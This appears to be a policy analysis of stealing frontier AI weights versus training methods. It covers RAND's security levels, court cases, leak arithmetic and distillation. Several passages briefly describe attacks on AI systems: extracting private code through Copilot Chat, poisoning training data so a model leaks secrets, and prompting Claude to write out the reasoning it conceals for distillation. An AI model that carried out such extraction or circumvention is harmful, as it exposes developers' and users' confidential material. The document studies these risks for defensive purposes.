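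If that is right, a thief who steals one model catches up with the leading developers without paying for a training run, but falls behind again as they train the next one. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly or learn to develop models independently. A developer that loses one model but stops the next three thefts has therefore kept most of its lead. A model's weights are also most valuable as soon as training ends, before anyone outside the company has anything like them, so a company that tightens security only at public release leaves them exposed during those weeks.

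The market for stolen weights should be weak for the same reason. Banerjee suggests that other governments might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that one would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

A stolen model's loss of value relative to newer models is little comfort when the harm depends on its absolute capability. Pilz and colleagues mention that some skills have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and later progress hardly mattered. The same may be true of some harmful uses. If a stolen model already gives a competent group all the help it needs with a weapon, it remains just as useful to them after a developer releases a better model.

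A model that lags the frontier can still produce working cyberattacks. In a case from October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the best closed models in hacking. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before most users receive the update, and the researchers had GLM-5.3 study such fixes and work out how to attack browsers that still lacked them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 apiece, and that each attack needed a single click from the victim.

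A stolen model's absolute value does decline when defences improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them, and AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for this preparation. In two years, a hacking model stolen today would face software that much stronger models had already checked, at least where somebody had installed the fixes. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may greatly favour the attacker, and the human immune system can't be updated like software. A stolen model could therefore remain a threat to public health long after browser makers had fixed the weaknesses it could exploit.

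Eventually the thief has little reason to keep using the stolen copy. If better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given capability to a third each year, as *The Price of Progress* suggests, then after two years a new model as good as the stolen one costs a ninth as much to run, even without cheaper chips. The stolen model also still needs a data-centre server, while Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The capability is still dangerous by then, but the theft adds little to the danger.

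### How long a stolen method lasts

A stolen method loses value differently from a stolen model. It isn't tied to one level of capability, so the thief can use it in every later model, and it saves more money as the thief's training runs get bigger. It may keep its full value for years and then lose most of it in a day, when somebody publishes it, rediscovers it or finds something better. A better method makes it useless, while publication or rediscovery only ends the thief's advantage over others.

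The transformer has remained useful for nine years, but its inventors published it in 2017 rather than keeping it secret. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it kept most of the training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a comparable model, and described how it had trained it. Anyone who had stolen OpenAI's method would have had a head start of a few months.

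The rule for dividing a training budget lasted longer. Researchers published one version in 2020 and a better one in 2022. Ho and colleagues calculate that the better version cut the computation needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. If the 2020 version had been a secret, a thief could have used it for two years before it became a handicap.

Many methods would probably help a thief less than their inventors' measurements imply. Ho and colleagues expect some techniques, such as particular ways of splitting text into tokens, to stop helping as models get larger. Methods also overlap, so a thief who already has good ones would gain less from another. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they tested, they measured savings of a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate savings.

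The methods that stay valuable longest as secrets may be those that provide large gains only in large training runs. According to Ho's account of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A rival who tested such a method in a small experiment might see a modest gain and drop it. To learn its full value, the rival would have to pay for much larger tests of it and of every other idea that looked equally modest. A thief who knows which method the leading developer kept can skip those tests.

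## A stolen training method compared with a stolen model

A thief can use a stolen model as soon as they have a server that can run it, whereas a stolen training method is useful only once someone trains a model with it. Which theft does more damage therefore depends mostly on whether the thief can train models.

### What the thief can do with each

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between using frontier AI and being able to build it. Weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", so someone who has them can run or fine-tune the model without doing any research. A method provides a "generative advantage" because it can improve several generations of models, which is why the researchers consider some methods more valuable than any single model. But they add that a stolen method only helps an actor with the computing power, data and engineering talent to use it, and that anyone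 else would have to sell it or pass it on.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that helped turn language models into usable assistants. People pick the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. Someone who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it in 2017 would not have had a model to run, but they could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable.

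They might have waited a long time to benefit, though. OpenAI's best-known paper on training a large language model this way came out in 2022, and the language models of 2017 were too weak to make good assistants no matter how much feedback they received.

A stolen training method helps only a group that can afford to train with it. Suppose the leading developer spends $300 million on a training run, using a secret method that makes training three times as efficient. A rival without the method would have to spend $900 million to match the result. Stealing the method would save the rival $600 million, and would save it twice as much on a run twice as expensive. A group with $1 million would gain nothing from the same theft because it still couldn't afford the $300 million run, whereas stealing the weights would let it skip the run altogether.

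Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how methods can make up for a shortage of hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks using about a tenth of the training compute, partly because of better algorithms and distillation. Copying DeepSeek may still be beyond a small company's means. The $5.6 million it reported spending on V3's final training run left out the earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

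Post-training methods are an important exception because F is small for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a small team, or even one person, could apply one to a model that is already public. A stolen technique for making open-weight models better at hacking could therefore be useful to criminal groups that could never afford a frontier training run.

### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding methods first

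Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that methods needed strict protection years before weights did. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would not help China much. In his view, the important weights would be those of future systems able to do AI research themselves. Nobody had trained such systems yet, but researchers were already finding the methods for building them. If those methods leaked in 2024, he argued, even perfect security around the finished weights a few years later would come too late.

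Aschenbrenner estimated that if better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, a two-year lead in methods is worth nine times the computing power, and a four-year lead about 80 times. By comparison, he thought American limits on chip exports raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold. In his view, the United States was going to great lengths for that advantage while letting methods that gave a similar one leak out at parties. He expected the most important ideas to reach China within 12 to 24 months.

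His argument about timing has held up well. Reinforcement learning, one of the ideas he had in mind, became the basis of the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced later that year. A thief who took that method in mid-2024 could still be using it, but free models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

Other parts of the argument look weaker. Aschenbrenner expected developers to hit a "data wall", where they would run out of good text, bigger training runs would stop helping, and further progress would require new ideas. But pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, has kept falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to a similar record from OpenAI. Better data and unpublished methods may account for part of the fall, so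 it doesn't prove that scale alone was enough.

Aschenbrenner also expected a few American companies to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a public site where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, while Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek had 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. That is a modest lead, though votes on everyday answers may not reflect larger differences in research or hacking.

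The small gap could mean that the secrets leaked, as he feared. Or other companies could have found the same methods themselves, read about them or distilled the leading models. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but the answer affects how much secrecy can help. If rivals need four months to work out a method on their own, as DeepSeek may have done with reasoning models, even very strict secrecy delays them by about four months. Secrecy helps most with methods that rivals would otherwise take years to find.

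At least one developer now treats its methods as worth hiding. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help competitors move faster. This is far more guarded than the casual attitude Aschenbrenner complained about, though it is little evidence of how well the company would resist a spy.

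### A compact idea that needs little hardware

A stolen method would help far more people if training a model with it were cheap. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work like a brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that training will eventually become cheap. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm with a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

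Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and that one design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. So a compact algorithm with these abilities exists, although nobody yet knows how it works.

Based on his views about which calculations the brain performs, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. He estimates that this would take a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. He also thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

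Byrnes is pessimistic about governance. He thinks the actors able to train such a system "will probably number in the tens of thousands" around the world, so knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally. Ten H100s would be "all-but-impossible to track or govern". The only way he sees to slow down deliberately would require "excellent secrecy on the algorithms" and a single group, far ahead of everyone else, that gives up its lead to do safety work. He expects this to gain months at best.

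The number of people who could use a stolen insight of this kind depends on how much computing it needs. The table covers three budgets, using the same assumptions as the earlier frontier-run example (25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour).

| Training run | Operations | Cost | Chips and time | Who could train it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's, close to Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | $45,000 | 10 chips for 3 months | Individuals, small companies, criminal groups |
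| The same as GPT-4's | 2 × 10^25 | $45 million | 10,000 chips for 3 months | Many governments, large companies, well-funded start-ups |
| A thousand times a human lifetime of learning | 3 × 10^26 | $675 million | 100,000 chips for 5 months | A few companies and states |

If training a model with the method costs $45,000, guarding the weights achieves almost nothing once the method leaks, because a criminal group with $1 million could train about 20 such models. Until the method leaks, the weights still need guarding, partly because they can reveal some of it. If training costs $45 million, theft of the method would let many new actors train a model, but limits on chip sales could still stop some of them. If it costs $675 million, only organisations close to the frontier could use the method, and everyone else would want the finished weights.

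In the first long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the commenter thinks that early versions of the new algorithm would need much more computing power than later ones. An early version might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, but companies with large clusters would use it anyway, perhaps combined with language models. The commenter expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Modern language models took many years of research, even though the commenter thinks their core is simple enough to fit in a 30-page guide.

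This objection is more convincing than Byrnes's sudden jump. The brain proves that an efficient algorithm is possible, but it gives little evidence of how efficient the first working version will be, and Byrnes doesn't defend the hardware guess in the post. But the objection affects only the order of events. If the method keeps improving, the cost falls from the bottom row of the table towards the top one, so stealing the idea would at first help only large organisations and later almost anyone. Another commenter estimated that a training run equal to a human lifetime of learning, 3 × 10^23 operations, already cost about $200,000 in 2025. The table's assumptions give about $675,000, which is still within the criminal group's budget.

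### Stolen models that can do research

Byrnes also predicted, wrongly it now seems, that language models would remain useful tools, like a programmer's editor, and never become autonomous researchers. If a stolen model can do research, the thieves may get it to work out the methods they didn't steal. Aschenbrenner considered the theft of such a model the most frightening kind. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that speeds up AI research fivefold, which a lagging country could steal and use to overtake the leaders.

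Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the February share at under 1%. Both figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

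*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing models directly with human experts on eight open-ended research tasks typical of frontier AI development. The model chose each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model drew conclusions and chose the next one. It could use up to 40 hours of one H100 chip. For each task, the benchmark compared the computing the model needed with that of the best attempt by an expert from a pool of 24. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Progress looks much slower when measured by models' final scores, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

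TasteVal gave the models a problem to solve, but models are worse at judging which projects deserve the effort. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5, then used the scores to build 92 pairs with a preferred proposal in each. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. This weakness would hurt a thief less than the original developer, because the thief is trying to rediscover things that already worked, some of which are visible in the stolen model's architecture.

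Computing power is a more serious limit, because copies of the model need chips, and so do the experiments that test their ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the prospect of a model designing its own successor given "enough compute", but adds that "we are not there yet".

Anthropic's own recent progress shows how much this matters. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts METR's estimate of AI's share at 80%, but argues that it falls below half after accounting for the extra chips Anthropic would have bought to keep up with its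 faster researchers. The argument uses a simple model:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. If a thief had 1% of the developer's research computing but somehow had as much labour, research would go at about 13% of the developer's speed, so a year of the developer's work would take eight years. But AI labour also runs on chips. If the same thief relied entirely on the stolen model for labour and could run only 1% as many copies, research would go at 1% of the developer's speed. With half the developer's chips, the speed would be between 50% and 73%.

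The exponents are rough, and the formula describes new research, which is harder than catching up. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a stolen AI researcher is mainly useful to a government or a large company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also suggests that faster labour has limited effect, with a guess that making researchers five times as fast would only double the pace of AI progress. If Banerjee's fivefold figure refers to labour, the country in the example would gain much less than that figure implies.

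A thief with few chips could still rediscover some methods. At $2 an hour, TasteVal's entire experiment budget is $80 per run, so a small group could afford thousands of studies of that size. The group might find a good post-training technique this way and apply it to the stolen model. It would be much less likely to find a method like the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

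## How training methods leak and what it takes to keep them secret

A developer can keep its weights on a small number of guarded servers, but its researchers have to know its training methods, talk about them and write them into code. The same method may be in a code repository, a slide deck, a chat thread and the memories of several hundred people, and a thief needs only one of these.

RAND published its study of the problem, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues searched the literature on AI security and past thefts, held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and interviewed eight experts individually. Twenty experts contributed to the workshop, half of them in person. They judged which attacks each of RAND's five categories of attacker could carry out, and how well security measures would stop them. The researchers then compared the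 two sets of scores and adjusted levels of protection that were too weak or too strong.

The study is therefore a careful collection of expert opinions and did not test any company's defences. Most of the experts worked in security, including four security engineers and three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people). Only one was an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to how methods leak than to how much each precaution would slow a research team.

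### What makes a method hard to guard

RAND sorts methods into three kinds. Pretraining methods include network designs and ways of cleaning data. Post-training methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback. Inference and deployment methods make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers, for example with a good scaffold. RAND's definition of a method covers both the idea and the working code, but not weights, raw data or common knowledge.

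How hard a method is to guard depends on four properties:

- Size: some methods fit in a few sentences, while others need tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: a method that hundreds of engineers use has more ways out than one that a small team keeps to itself.
- Medium: a thief needs different techniques to get at code, printed documents and people's memories.
- Observability: anyone using a reasoning model can see that it reasons, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

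Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Developers therefore can't count on their best methods being bulky enough to be hard to steal. They also can't rely on a single precaution for each method, because a training recipe that exists in code, in a document and in someone's head can be stolen in three ways.

### Why conversation matters as much as hacking

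The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights, and 38 of them come from the 2024 report. The six new ones are:

- questions that draw secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information

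Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing a weights file. A person speaking at 150 words a minute conveys about 15 bytes a second. At that rate, they could describe a method in fair detail in ten minutes, but would need about 2,000 years to dictate a one-terabyte file.

The experts consistently name human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as their top concern. AI researchers like to discuss their work, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. A spy can ask them a technical question at a conference dinner without arousing suspicion. Governments also run more elaborate operations when the stakes are high. RAND cites a 2004 case in which Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

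Hacking is still a major route, and it works more easily for methods than for weights. A researcher's laptop may hold a whole method, but breaking into it would be only the first of many steps towards stealing the weights. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

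AI tools can also leak training methods. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest code from a project that the user has no permission to see. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects. This risk will be hard to avoid as AI does more of the research, because models can hardly do that work without access to the methods.

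### Two cases that reached court

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he began stealing files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he took thousands of pages, including details of the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

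In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out half of those convictions, the seven counts of economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the seven counts of trade-secret theft stand, though he considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1, Ding was sentenced to a year in prison minus a day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also mentions two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities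 over trade secret theft*).

The case is good evidence that one employee can get a large number of confidential documents out of a big technology company, but much weaker evidence that a rival gained anything. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury in closing arguments that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Much of the material also concerned chips and data centres, which RAND's definition of a method only partly covers. A sentence of less than a year seems a weak deterrent for secrets of this kind, given that RAND's example of a stolen training recipe, though fictional, is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing.

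Elon Musk's xAI had even less success in court when it accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the lawsuit on June 15, 2026, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to misappropriate the secrets. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Lin did not let it try again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff.

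That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't show that departing engineers took nothing with them. But it illustrates how little a lawsuit can do about knowledge that moves with people. The former employer has to show what the new one knew, usually without access to the new employer's internal conversations. Ding left evidence by copying thousands of pages, but an engineer who simply remembers an idea leaves none. Court records therefore probably miss most leaks of the kind that worried RAND's experts, and nobody knows how many there are.

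### Five levels of protection

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are based on the same five categories of attacker as its levels for weights. Each includes the weight-security measures of the same level and adds more, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company can still protect its weights more strictly than its methods, as in RAND's example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

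Protecting training methods differs from protecting weights mainly because it requires compartmentalisation, which means dividing a company's secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups they need. Weights are a single asset and require one strong barrier. From level 2 of RAND's 2024 scale upwards, they stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many kinds of theft. Methods can't be confined to servers because employees need to know them to do their work, so a company can only limit how many people know each one.

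Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret recipe that greatly reduces the cost of training, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different data mixtures. At a company with no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. The table shows what happens instead at each level.

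| Level | Some of the added measures | How Chen gets her answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring software on key devices | She opens the other team's files, as any employee could. |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, access by job role, exit procedures for departing staff | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. |
| ISL3 | Background checks on new staff, no personal devices for research, software that flags unusual behaviour | A researcher with access writes a summary that leaves out the recipe. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert. |
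| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access to the most sensitive methods, travel limits | Two people approve the summary. Her copy carries a unique hidden mark. |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, no remote work, possibly housing on site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer checks the summary, and staff hand it over on a storage device. |

Moving up the security levels changes more for an attacker than for Chen. At ISL1, one stolen password may give access to every method the company has. At ISL2, it gives access only to what Chen's team has and what others have shared with her. At ISL3, an employee who tries to collect secrets from many teams leaves a trail of unusual requests that may get them caught. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all of the team's servers still can't read the recipe.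 The company may also give different people slightly different versions of a secret, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

ISL5 limits how much any one person can give away, but even at that level someone inside a compartment can still describe what they know. The limit is useful when a competitive model depends on dozens of methods, because a thief then has to recruit people in several compartments, but less so when most of the value is in one short idea.

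The experts agreed about compartments, the importance of staff security and most of what ISL1 and ISL2 require. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. Nearly all accepted that the strictest measures in general were costly and that strong security was necessary, but they disagreed about whether the benefit of these measures justified the cost.

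### What the AI 2027 forecast expected by now

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gave methods a separate scale before RAND did. It split RAND's original security levels into one set for weights and another for "algorithmic secrets". It was published in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes almost fully automated within a few years.

Dean's definitions are stricter and easier to test than RAND's. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing a frontier model within two months. For secrets, Dean ranks everything the company learned in the past month by usefulness and takes the top 10 kilobytes. The company passes if it has a 95% chance of stopping the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte (about 170 words) of that material. Dean's figure for the weights, 2 terabytes, is about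 two billion times larger than 1 kilobyte, not about a million times as Dean states.

The forecast put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights in late 2024, and Google possibly at level 3. It expected leading American companies to reach level 3 for weights in 2026, mainly by restricting fast connections out of their data centres. It expected little improvement in the protection of secrets, so that through 2026 a criminal group with $1 million could still steal recent methods, and even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might work.

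Much of this pessimism comes from the number of people who know the secrets. Dean expected about 2,000 employees at the leading company to have access to important recent methods in 2026, and assumed that up to 1% of them would be leaking to China, either as spies or under pressure. That would be 20 people. If each person with access has an independent chance p of leaking, the chance that none of n people does is

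P(no leak) = (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance that nobody leaks the secret is almost zero for 2,000 people, 13% for 200 and 82% for 20. The 1% is a guess, based loosely on the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. But the calculation shows why RAND relies so heavily on compartments, and why modest ones achieve little against a determined state. If the number of people who know a secret is cut from 2,000 to 200, someone will still probably leak it.

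Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate the forecast was. RAND's 2026 study suggests that many frontier developers may already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, and describes ISL3 as something they could start on now. This fits Dean's expectation for secrets, though RAND did not audit any of them. Dean also expected Chinese companies to keep publishing their work as long as they were behind, and Moonshot was still releasing its weights in November 2026.

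In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and its developer responds by limiting access to recent methods to 200 people, then to about 100. Dean thought that even 200 closely watched employees would probably include a spy, and did not expect level 5 security for secrets until 2028.

### What secrecy does to a research company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect secrecy about methods to conflict with productivity more sharply than weight security does, because it affects how everyone works, not just the fairly small number of people who work directly with the weights. At ISL2, Chen has to wait for her manager. At ISL5, she can't discuss the answer with the people who wrote it, and she may never learn that another team has already solved her problem. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is difficult when nobody is allowed into more than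 one of the most secret compartments.

The rules would also make it harder to hire and keep staff. At ISL5, a company might limit its most sensitive methods to people with one country's security clearance. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that this is unworkable for American AI companies because too many of their key people are not citizens. Researchers who dislike the rules can also take what they know to a competitor. Strict security may therefore cause some of the leaks it is meant to prevent.

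The company becomes less open as early as ISL4, where it limits foreign travel and reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might relate to sensitive work. It also bans outside AI coding assistants for that work, although a leading developer can use its own models instead.

Neither RAND nor Brundage estimates how much these measures would slow research, but even a moderate slowdown could outweigh the benefit. A company that works 20% more slowly loses almost five months of progress over two years. That is more than it could have gained by keeping secret the methods behind reasoning models, which DeepSeek matched in four months. Longer-lasting secrets could justify the delay, but a company may not know in advance which of its methods will stay secret that long.

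### Brundage's case for guarding weights first

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes that an attacker needs to succeed only once and that a state may spend enormous sums, as in the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about $1 billion. He also accepts that companies are only months ahead of their nearest competitors, so none can accept, say, a 50% slowdown on its own.

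But Brundage thinks the doomers are wrong to treat everything a company might protect as one problem. He expects that guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets will be too costly, because people can memorise them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Like RAND in 2024, he considers weights easier to protect because they are large and few people need to handle them directly. Engineers could build data centres whose cables carry only limited amounts of approved kinds of traffic, and could require several people to authorise any transfer of the weights. He compares this to how companies protect the master keys behind secure websites. Billions of people rely on those keys every day without having access to them.

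He also answers the objection that leaked methods make weight security pointless. Methods are valuable because they help someone produce better weights or use them more effectively, and both require chips, which governments can control to some extent.

This argument is persuasive as long as training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The part about size is weaker now, given Brown and colleagues' work on compression, and the part about chips would fail if Byrnes is right that about ten chips will eventually be enough.

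Brundage does not rule out protecting some methods for a while, and RAND's levels allow for this. A company could keep most of its research at ISL2 and put a few methods, such as those that mainly help with weapons or hacking, in a small compartment with much stricter rules, with little effect on most researchers. The company would still have to recognise a dangerous method before its inventors had shared it widely within the company.

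## Copying capability through a model's answers: distillation and cheap post-training

Customers of a closed model can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation, without ever seeing its weights or the methods behind it. They need an account and a model to train, and don't have to break into anything.

### How distillation works

The distiller first collects tasks that require the skill it wants to copy, such as faulty programs to repair. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical collection has about a million tasks and that finding good ones is often the hardest part.

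The distiller sends each task to the stronger model, called the teacher, and filters what comes back. For a programming task, this can mean running the repaired program against tests and throwing away the answers that fail. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. Training reduces the error

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the task, y_t is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave to that token. The error is small if the student would probably have written the same text.

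When Google researchers introduced distillation for neural networks in 2015, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer, including wrong ones. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the finished text, so a student trained on that text learns less from each answer and needs more answers.

Copying answers alone works well for style, format and short tasks, but badly for hard mathematics problems, where the final number gives little indication of how to reach it. A distiller would much rather have the teacher's written reasoning, because the student then learns to predict every step. Several developers therefore hide the full reasoning or show customers only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning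 behind a finished response and write it out. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude used, but a student can still learn from it.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the scores become the rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude this way too. Lambert doubts that it helped much, because model graders are unreliable and a frontier model is too expensive to grade the huge number of attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

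### What a student gains in experiments

Training on a small amount of copied reasoning can improve a model substantially. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They selected 1,000 for difficulty, quality and variety, and trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Afterward, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, up from 8 before. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 49% to 57%.

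A model trained on all 59,000 examples took more than 50 times as long to train and solved only one more AIME problem. This suggests that the examples mostly taught the model to reason at length with knowledge it already had. If so, most of the capability came from the original training, which someone else had paid for, and the $14 of further training taught the model to use it.

Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models compares distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from a student model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from a larger model's answers and scored 55% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. On-policy distillation, a different kind from the student's earlier training, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, reinforcement learning would cost about $36,000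 and on-policy distillation $3,600.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher rates each token. The student therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes, which it can't learn from the teacher's answers because they rarely contain such mistakes. Alibaba could do this because it had the teacher's weights and could see its token probabilities. An outsider with an ordinary account can't, but Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that a rougher version works with only the teacher's text. They trained another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewarded the student when its answers passed for the teacher's.

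Copying a better model doesn't always produce a better student. The OpenThoughts project found in 2025 that QwQ-32B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on some of the same tests. In February 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that researchers had seen many cases where a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. A distiller therefore has to run its own experiments to find out which answers help.

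### The campaigns that American developers reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign from April 22 to June 5 with almost 25,000 accounts, as Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports.

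| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
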